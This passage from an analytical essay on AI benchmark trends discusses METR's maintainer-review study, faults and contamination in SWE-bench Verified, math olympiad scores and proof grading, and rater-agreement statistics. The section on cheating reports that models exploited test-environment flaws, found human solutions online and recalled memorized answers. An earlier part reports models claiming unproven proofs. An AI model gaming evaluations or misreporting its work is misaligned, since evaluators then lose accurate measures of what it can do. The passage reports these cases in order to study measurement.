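Dividing by 0.68 multiplies every merge rate, and therefore the yearly gain in merge rates, by about 1.47. The test scores don't change, because all the human patches pass the tests, so the test baseline is 100%.

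If $s$ is the yearly gain in test scores and $m$ the yearly gain in unadjusted merge rates, METR's two results are

$$s - m = 15.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s - \frac{m}{0.68} = 9.6$$

Solving these gives a gain of about 28 points a year on the tests and 12.5 with the maintainers, or 18.4 after the adjustment. Good human work scores 100% on the tests and 68% with the maintainers, so without the adjustment, a model that improved equally by both standards would appear to gain more slowly with the maintainers.

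METR's standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The gap in slope would then be between 5 and 13 points a year, before allowing for any other source of error. The gap in level would be between 16 and 30 points, so uncertainty in the baseline doesn't eliminate it.

We should also expect some gap in slope even if code quality doesn't change. Averaged over the five models, about 58% of patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or roughly two in five of those that passed. If that proportion had stayed constant, a rise of 28 points a year in test scores would have raised the unadjusted merge rate by only 11 points a year, leaving a gap of 17. The actual gap was 15.5. METR's results are therefore consistent with a roughly constant share of test-passing patches being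 good enough to merge, and they show no sign that newer models were passing more tests by writing worse code.

#### The same data as time horizons

METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

This sevenfold difference makes the gap look larger than the pass rates do. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a lower rate on every task can mean a much shorter horizon. SWE-bench Verified also has few very short or very long tasks, and its estimates of human time are broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the data to estimate some horizons.

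The maintainers' horizons for the five models, in order of release, were 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes. These values are consistent with many different trends. METR's confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months, and METR says that it is hard to take seriously.

### What the maintainers objected to

When a maintainer rejected a patch, METR recorded the main reason. The most serious was a failure of core functionality, meaning the patch didn't properly fix the issue. Some patches fixed the issue but broke other code. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as clumsy style or code that ignored the project's conventions.

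From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the merge rate rose sharply, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests and still failed at their main job. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. A chart of merge rates does not show this improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which helps explain why leaving it out shrinks the gap in slope.

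The share of patches that passed review stayed flat between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, even though the patches improved. Maintainers reject both patches that don't work and patches that work but need tidying, even though the tidying may take only a few minutes.

METR counted only the main complaint about each patch, so the share of complaints about style could grow without style getting worse. If a patch had a serious bug and ugly formatting, only the bug was counted. Once a later model avoided the bug, the formatting became the main complaint. In the August 2025 study, which listed every fault separately, formatting and typing problems were about as common in patches that failed the tests (73%) as in patches that passed them (75%), which suggests that these problems had been present all along.

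### Faulty tests and leaked answers

The automated tests are sometimes wrong too. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI staff picked out 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks, even though three experts had vetted every task in the benchmark when OpenAI put it together.

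Some of the tests were too narrow because they required details that the issue never mentioned. One task requires a tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original developer chose, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too wide. A task in the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so a model can fix that bug and still fail.

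The audit covered only the hardest part of the benchmark, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole. But 59.4% of the audited tasks is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a record of 80.9% would already be close to it. Some of the slowdown was therefore probably a ceiling effect.

Given OpenAI's result, METR's assumption that the tests never reject a good patch seems weaker, although METR's own check found a problem on only one issue in 27. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that models tended to fail, while METR examined a small, non-random selection. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR assumed, its merge rates are too low and the true gap is smaller.

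OpenAI also found a fault that raises scores, called contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

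To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task description word for word, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the exact change and the line numbers when given only a task's identification number.

This shows that the models remembered some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks only because of contamination, they would account for about 6 points of its score. Contamination affects a trend only if it differs between models, which can easily happen because each company chooses its own training data. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly depended on how much of it a model had already seen.

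Faulty tests lower the best models' scores and flatten the curve near the top. Contamination offsets some of these faults, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require.

### When a model cheats on the test

An automated grader can only check the result, so a model may pass without doing the task. METR excluded several runs from its August 2025 study because the model had found the human solution online.

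By 2026 this had become a serious problem for time horizons. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to score well by exploiting flaws in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
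|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the pace Kwa and colleagues measured up to early 2025, that gap would equal more than two and a half years of progress.

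None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though nobody knows whether it could have. Counting it as success rewards a skill the task was not meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be correct, but because METR used the trend to interpret the figures, they are not independent evidence for the trend.

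The amount of cheating seems to be changing, which does more harm than a steady amount would. Smith writes in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-assisted news report, that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with exploits allowed. The lenient estimate was a little over twice the usual one for GPT-5.4 and about 24 times the usual one for GPT-5.6 Sol. If later models cheat more, the usual rule will make progress look slower than it is, and the lenient rule will make it look faster.

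Other benchmarks have adopted rules like METR's. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks, found cheating on its leaderboard and now gives zero to any attempt that exploits a loophole, such as looking up the solution online. It also requires a full record of every successful attempt. But Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, points out that looking things up is sometimes part of the job, and that some tests are meant to measure how well a model uses the material around it. People therefore have to decide which research is legitimate, so a benchmark with such rules is no longer scored purely by machine. If people become stricter or more lenient in these decisions, the benchmark's trend could shift, just as it could if an essay test changed markers.

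### Newer models

All five models in METR's maintainer study date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

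The maintainers turned their standards into a rubric for each task rather than reviewing the models' patches themselves. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the code. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and a patch that passes them all earns points on the remaining criteria. Automated tests check whatever they can, and an LLM judge assesses matters such as readability. Each rubric's author had to write four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to make sure that the rubric separated good work from mediocre work.

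One task asks for a new function that prints warning messages, for use throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 sends the first line of a long warning through the new function and prints the remaining lines directly. The program behaves correctly, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of this one will move. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch gets no credit.

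At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Later, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model. With 50 tasks, luck alone is unlikely to explain a jump of about 20 points, so at least one measure of mergeable code has risen quickly since METR's study.

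These figures come from a company that sells a coding agent and from the maker of the winning model. The benchmark has also changed. Version 1.1 gives a zero to attempts that made unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. A trend across versions would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the rules. Because a single blocker reduces the whole score to zero, a steep rise could also reflect models eliminating their last few faults after years of steadier improvement.

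Tests can cover some of the maintainers' standards that *SWE-bench Verified* left out. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds tests based on objections that maintainers raised in real reviews, such as a loss of compatibility with older code. Many patches that passed the ordinary tests failed the added ones. Part of the gap between test results and maintainers' reviews therefore comes from what people chose to test, and only the rest depends on judgment that is hard to automate.

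Maintainers are not a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes that were meant to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the main workload slower. Merge rates from everyday projects can also mislead, because people often merge their own pull requests. In the study, projects merged 80% of human pull requests and 41% of ag agents' pull requests. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates are 35% for humans and 39% for agents.

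Data from everyday work are also less encouraging than FrontierCode's results. In June 2026 a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for two and a half weeks, and many developers had to go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua, a researcher at Harvard, used the interruption as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of her paper, reports that the switch barely changed how much of the developers' work got merged, and that five model upgrades during the year brought no reliable increase.

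A flat result here is weak evidence about the models' ability. Developers choose which jobs to give a model and correct its output before submitting it, so a weaker model may require more effort from them without reducing what they get merged. That effort has also become hard to measure. METR began a second trial of developer productivity in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged its data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers were probably the ones AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small.

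## Mathematics: final answers and graded proofs

Two good programmers can disagree about whether a patch is fit to merge, but mathematicians have a stricter standard, because an argument with a real gap isn't a proof. Mathematics also has well-established contests in both formats. In some, contestants submit only a number, and in others they write proofs that experts mark by hand.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is graded only on final answers. It has 15 questions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and each correct answer earns a point. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand, so guessing blindly scores practically zero. An informed guess is much more likely to be right. A contestant who works out a few small cases and spots a pattern gets the same point as one who can prove that the pattern continues.

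Strong AIME scores help students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days, and each proof earns 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Graders use a marking scheme that lists the partial results that earn credit, and they accept valid solutions that the scheme doesn't cover.

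*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scale to four levels: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for nothing useful. Olympiad graders only occasionally use the middle of the scale. At the 2026 IMO, 26 of the US team's 36 marks were 7s, five were 4s or 5s, and five were 0s or 1s (International Mathematical Olympiad, *Team Score Distribution*, 2026). Olympiad marking is therefore close to pass/fail, which can make steady improvement look sudden.

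### From under 5% to full marks

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 USAMO to leading models within hours of the problems' release that March. Each model tried every problem four times. All four graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one, and two of them marked each solution independently. The six models in the first round averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, although the best models at the time rivalled top human contestants on AIME.

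The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They often took a pattern in small cases as proof of a general rule, which works well when only the answer is graded. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that the answer to Problem 5 was all even numbers, but then boxed the single number 2 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this to training methods that reward a boxed final answer.

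They later added newer models, and the scores rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 got 9.1 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3. DeepSeek's original R1 had scored 2.0, and the version released in May scored 12.6. Most of these points came from the two easiest problems. Solutions were also online by then, so the later models may have seen them in training. Luong and colleagues found an example of this risk in xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which scored 76.2% on the 2025 USAMO problems but 11.1% on new problems of similar difficulty.

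In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six IMO problems perfectly, for 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI, which had not entered officially, announced the same score for an experimental model. A panel of former IMO participants graded that model's proofs, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*.

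Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that these scores revealed little about new abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the five solved problems at 25 or below on his difficulty scale and the sixth at 50, so any system with ability between those levels would have scored 35. Google had already announced in May that a Deep Think model had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. In March, Epoch's writer had also judged that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed for many of these problems. He thought the main advance was in reliability, because each system wrote five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission. Nearly pass/fail marking heavily rewards such reliability.

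The scores kept rising. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests. The percentages in the table are shares of the available points.

| Contest | Best AI score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025, first round of models | 5% | Two experts per problem |
| USAMO 2025, with models added later | 30% | Two experts per problem |
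| IMO, July 2025 | 83% | Official coordinators |
| Putnam (US undergraduates), December 2025 | 86% | Official jury |
| USAMO, March 2026 | 98% | LLM judges, then human review |
| IMO, July 2026 | 100% | Official graders |

A DeepSeek model earned the Putnam score using a system that checks and revises its own proofs. That score would have ranked among the top three human contestants. GPT-5.5, which came out the month after the contest, scored the 98%, while GPT-5.4 scored 95%. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the first perfect IMO score by an AI model came from dots-note-3.0, made by the Chinese social-media company RedNote. GMA Network reported that Huawei's model also got full marks.

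Nobody adjusts contest scores for differences in difficulty between years, as ETS does for the GRE, but the students' results give a rough idea of those differences. A gold medal required 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, when only eight students scored above 39. The 2026 problems were probably harder, so the rise in AI scores from 35 to 42 may understate the improvement.

The best models have now reached the ceiling on these contests, as they did earlier on AIME. GPT-5.5 scored only three points more than GPT-5.4 on the 2026 USAMO. The gap was much wider on BrokenArXiv, a MathArena test that asks models to prove false statements taken from altered research abstracts. A model passes if it points out that the statement is false or admits that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 passed 38%.

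### The same solutions marked both ways

AIME and USAMO use different problems, so a gap between their scores could come from the problems as well as the format. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Open Proof Corpus* by marking the same solutions twice. They collected solutions with correct final answers to 112 contest problems and had experienced judges check the reasoning.

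Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Roughly a third of o3's correct answers therefore came with a faulty proof, compared with fewer than one in ten of Gemini's.

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the formats on a larger scale with IMO-Bench. It has 400 short-answer problems and 60 proof problems, half basic and half advanced. Human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7.

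| Model | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to the gold-medal system, the final-answer score rose by 12 points and the advanced proof score by 48. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success roughly doubled on final answers and rose about ninefold on advanced proofs, so the shape of the scale doesn't explain the difference. But Google used these benchmarks while developing the gold-medal system, which may have favoured it.

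Final answers can also need interpretation. A model might write "all real numbers except −4" when the answer key gives the same set in interval notation, so a language model compared the answers with the key. This grader disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800 solutions. AIME avoids the problem by allowing only whole numbers.

### Automatic proof graders

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to hand it to language models. Early attempts went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer, then had them mark the 2025 USAMO proofs. The average scores out of 42 for two pairs of older and newer models were:

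| Grader | R1, original | R1, May 2025 | o1-pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2.0 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.4 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.3 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 21.8 |

Human experts gave the new R1 six times as many points as the old one, but o3-mini scored it slightly lower than the old one. All three LLM graders also showed almost no progress from o1-pro to o3, while the experts' marks showed a large gain. The lenient graders gave points for wrong or unjustified steps, so even the weakest models got a third to a half of the marks, and a valid proof added little.

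Later graders did better. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Across 14 public models, the correlation between the grader's average scores and the experts' was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, it was 0.87. The scores are averages over 30 problems, which smooths out random mistakes. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly a grader marks. A grader that scored every model ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

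Grading a single proof is harder. In another part of IMO-Bench, models had to sort 1,000 solutions into four quality levels without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right level 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Deciding whether a proof is right or wrong is easier than awarding partial credit. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4%). *RefGrader* (2025) found that model graders tend to overmark weak and half-finished solutions (0 to 4 points) and are more accurate on solutions worth 5 or more. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes one reason. A student's proof defined a graph incorrectly and then applied a valid theorem to it. The model credited each rubric item separately, although the first mistake made the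 later steps meaningless.

This leniency compresses the range of scores, as GPT-4's did with GRE essays, because weaker models write more of the half-right proofs that graders overmark. In MathArena's 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a judge, gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while the final human-reviewed score was 47.0%. It gave GPT-5.4's proofs 95.2%, the same as the reviewed score, so its marks showed a gap of 29 points between the two models instead of 48. GPT-5.4, as a judge, was within a point of the reviewed score for both models. However, the reviewers started from the automatic grades, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent markings would be.

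Using several judges doesn't help if they make the same mistake. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron system, which scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold cutoff. Its internal graders had estimated about 32, and so did a separate jury of models that marked the proofs afterwards. The whole discrepancy came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of graders gave credit to proofs that earned only one point each from the official graders.

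### What a proof checker changes

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the score does not depend on how strict a grader is. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For ArXivLean, a set of 41 theorems from recent research papers, a language model translates each statement into Lean, a human expert checks the translation, and a separate tool stops models from changing the statement's meaning.

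A Lean test also measures an extra skill, since the model must know the mathematics and be able to express it in code. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, in mid-2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of the Putnam problems it was evaluated on in ordinary prose, while the best specialised Lean model they compared it with proved less than 19% of the benchmark. Lean also gives no partial credit, so it rejects a proof with a small slip that an Olympiad grader might give 6 points. If researchers switched from prose to Lean partway through a trend, scores could fall without any loss of mathematical ability.

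Scores on machine-graded proofs can also stay flat. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each solved seven of ArXivLean's 41 theorems (17.1%) in spring 2026, even though GPT-5.5 did better on MathArena's other tests. Some of the theorems may need thousands of lines of code, and the models had to write the proofs without the long search that specialised systems use. With so few theorems, several of them far too hard for the models, a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed.

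Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is clear or interesting. MathArena's human judges found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while those by Qwen3.5 were often too short and those by GLM 5 too wordy. None of these differences would show up in a Lean score, and most don't show up in an Olympiad score either. On Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, Google's and OpenAI's systems used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence, and they still got full marks.

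### Are proofs too easy to check?

Human-graded proof scores rose from under 5% to 100% in 16 months, so human grading doesn't by itself produce a flat trend. Over the same period, scores on AIME, which can be graded with a fixed answer key, had little room left to rise.

A sceptic could object that proofs are a poor stand-in for essays because their correctness is almost a matter of fact. The Open Proof Corpus supports this. When its judges disagreed, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error, and pointing it out could settle the matter. Two teachers can disagree about whether an essay is thoughtful even if both have read it carefully.

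The difference also affects how companies can train models. Moshkov and colleagues improved one of their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and based the rewards on another model's judgments of its proofs. This works only if the judgments are mostly right. Developers have no equally dependable way to reward good essays, so proof writing may really have improved faster than essay writing, regardless of how the tests are graded.

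The reply is mostly right, but it changes the explanation for flat scores. If essay scores stay flat while proof scores rise sharply, the likely causes are vague criteria or slower improvement in the writing, not simply human grading. Testing fields that lie between essays and proofs could tell us more. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes submitting AI work wherever people already judge each other's work, as happened at the IMO, and suggests law reviews, short-story contests and the best-paper awards at machine-learning conferences.

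## Disagreement among graders and its effect on a trend

Some kinds of disagreement among graders harm a comparison between model generations more than others. Random error leaves the measured gain correct on average but makes it less certain. Wrong pass/fail verdicts usually shrink the measured gain, and changing graders between generations can make a gain appear where none exists.

### Measures of agreement

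The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. The table below, from *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, compares GPT-4 with e-rater, ETS's scoring program, on 246 responses to the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Each cell is a percentage of all the responses. The scale runs from 1 to 5, but e-rater gave no 1s.

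| GPT-4's score | e-rater: 2 | e-rater: 3 | e-rater: 4 | e-rater: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 19.9 | 22.4 | 0.4 | 43.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.1 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 6.5 | 39.0 | 49.6 | 4.9 | 100 |

The two agreed exactly on 50% of the responses and differed by one point on another 47%. But both gave mostly 3s and 4s, so they would often have matched by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

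$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each grader assigned the same mix of scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For these responses $p_e$ is 0.36, so kappa is only 0.22.

Kappa counts a difference of one point as badly as a difference of four. Quadratic weighted kappa instead penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

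$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that got score $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. In the TOEFL table, the average squared difference is 0.60, compared with 1.30 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is $1 - 0.60/1.30 = 0.54$. The same scores give an agreement of 50%, 0.22 or 0.54, depending on the statistic.

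Both kappas also depend on how varied the work is. Suppose two graders each give a 4 to 90% of essays and a 5 to the rest, with no relation between their choices. They will agree on 82% of the essays, but kappa will be zero. Scores for language models' essays are concentrated in a similar way. Human raters gave nearly all of GPT-4's GRE essays a 4 or a 5. A low kappa on such essays doesn't mean the graders gave very different scores.

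The main weakness of these statistics for studying trends is that they combine differences in graders' severity with random error. On the TOEFL responses, e-rater scored 0.36 points higher than GPT-4 on average, and this gap accounts for about a fifth of the squared disagreement. Correlation, by contrast, ignores differences in severity.

### Agreement in essay marking

The ETS researchers had GPT-4 score 1,581 responses from the GRE, Praxis and TOEFL, although the sample sizes listed with the weighted kappas add up to 1,172. They gave GPT-4 the rubric but no scored examples, whereas ETS had built e-rater to predict human scores.

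| Test | GPT-4 and human (weighted kappa) | e-rater and human (weighted kappa) | Two humans (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Praxis | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The last column slightly overstates how well the human graders agree, because a correlation ignores any consistent difference in how harshly they score. The samples are also small. On the 123 TOEFL responses that two people had scored, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.79 with the second person's, which is higher than the correlation between the two people. On a larger set of 339, GPT-4's correlation with the first person was only 0.61.

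Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has far more data. English exam boards mix answers already marked by senior examiners into each examiner's pile, typically about one in twenty, and compare the two marks. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from summer 2017, nearly all of them from these checks. They estimated that a candidate's chance of getting the grade implied by the senior examiners' marks was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of getting that grade or a neighbouring one was above 0.95 in every qualification.

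The HEPI article *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from a British higher-education think tank, counts any grade that differs from the senior examiner's as wrong. Rhead and colleagues are more cautious, because some answers could legitimately earn more than one mark and the exam boards record only one. Even a small disagreement can change a grade if the grade boundaries are only a few marks apart.

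Average marks were much more accurate than individual grades. In physics, the examiners' average mark was typically within 2% of the senior examiners' for a single paper and within 1% for a whole qualification, because errors on different questions partly cancel. A trend in AI scores is a comparison of averages, so graders who often misjudge single essays may still measure the trend well.

#### Reliability

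Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people or models tested. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, measured it on 120 essays that 30 students wrote for an Advanced Placement Chinese exam. Two people and seven language models scored every essay. Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores into parts due to students, tasks, graders and their combinations, which lets researchers predict the reliability of other designs. With two tasks and two graders, reliability was 0.81 for human graders and 0.71 for language models.

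Like kappa, reliability falls when the candidates are close in ability. If the students' true abilities had been half as spread out, the same human graders, marking in the same way, would have had a reliability of about 0.52. The newest AI models are also close in ability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), LLM judges scored many models on four sets of questions. On three of the four sets, differences between ten leading models made up only 2–4% of the variation in scores. For a trend, the size of the error in points is therefore more useful than the reliability.

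### Random error in a points score

Suppose a model's answers improve from 50 to 60 points out of 100, and graders err at random by about 15 points per answer. The errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the expected measured gain is still 10 points. A particular study might measure a gain of 4 or 16 points, but studies would not tend to underestimate the gain.

Random grading error shrinks a gain when researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation of the scores, as they often do to compare different tests. If true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and graders add random error with a standard deviation of 15, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 25. A gain of 10 points is then 0.4 standard deviations, instead of the 0.5 it would be without grading error.

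Correcting for disagreement among graders barely changes GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in GRE writing. Even if the reliability of the human scores were as low as 0.7, the lead would rise only from about 0.14 to 0.16 standard deviations, so the gap between writing and the machine-scored sections would remain.

### Wrong pass/fail verdicts

Random error has a different effect on pass/fail results. A good answer can only lose by a grader's mistake and a bad answer can only benefit, so mistakes push the pass rate towards the middle. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the effect with two numbers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that the grader fails. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the expected pass rate is

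$$p = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

The last term is the same for both model generations if the error rates are, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$\text{observed gain} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1) \times \text{true gain}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, the multiplier is 0.65. A true rise from 40% to 70% appears as a rise from 46% to 65.5%, so a gain of 30 points looks like 19.5. With this grader, a model with no good answers would still pass 20% of the time, and a perfect model would pass only 85% of the time. Models with a true pass rate below about 57% therefore look better than they are, and models above it look worse. Adding more tasks makes the measured pass rate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

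#### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, $(0.655 + 0.80 - 1)/0.65$ recovers the true 70%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. METR's division by 0.68, the share of already merged human patches that its maintainers accepted, is the same formula with specificity set to 1.

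The correction requires a grader who does better than chance, meaning that $q_1 + q_0$ is greater than 1. Both error rates are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct verdicts are known, and they must also hold for the answers under test. The share of good answers can differ between the two sets, which is useful for a trend because newer models usually get more answers right.

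Dividing by 0.65 enlarges the random error in the gain by the same factor as the gain itself. The corrected gain is right on average, but it is no easier to distinguish from chance, and uncertainty about the error rates makes it slightly harder. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, it could take about 200 calibration answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test answers.

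They also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It reduced the bias for all six models they tested, and the confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on these votes to beat simply averaging the human verdicts used for calibration.

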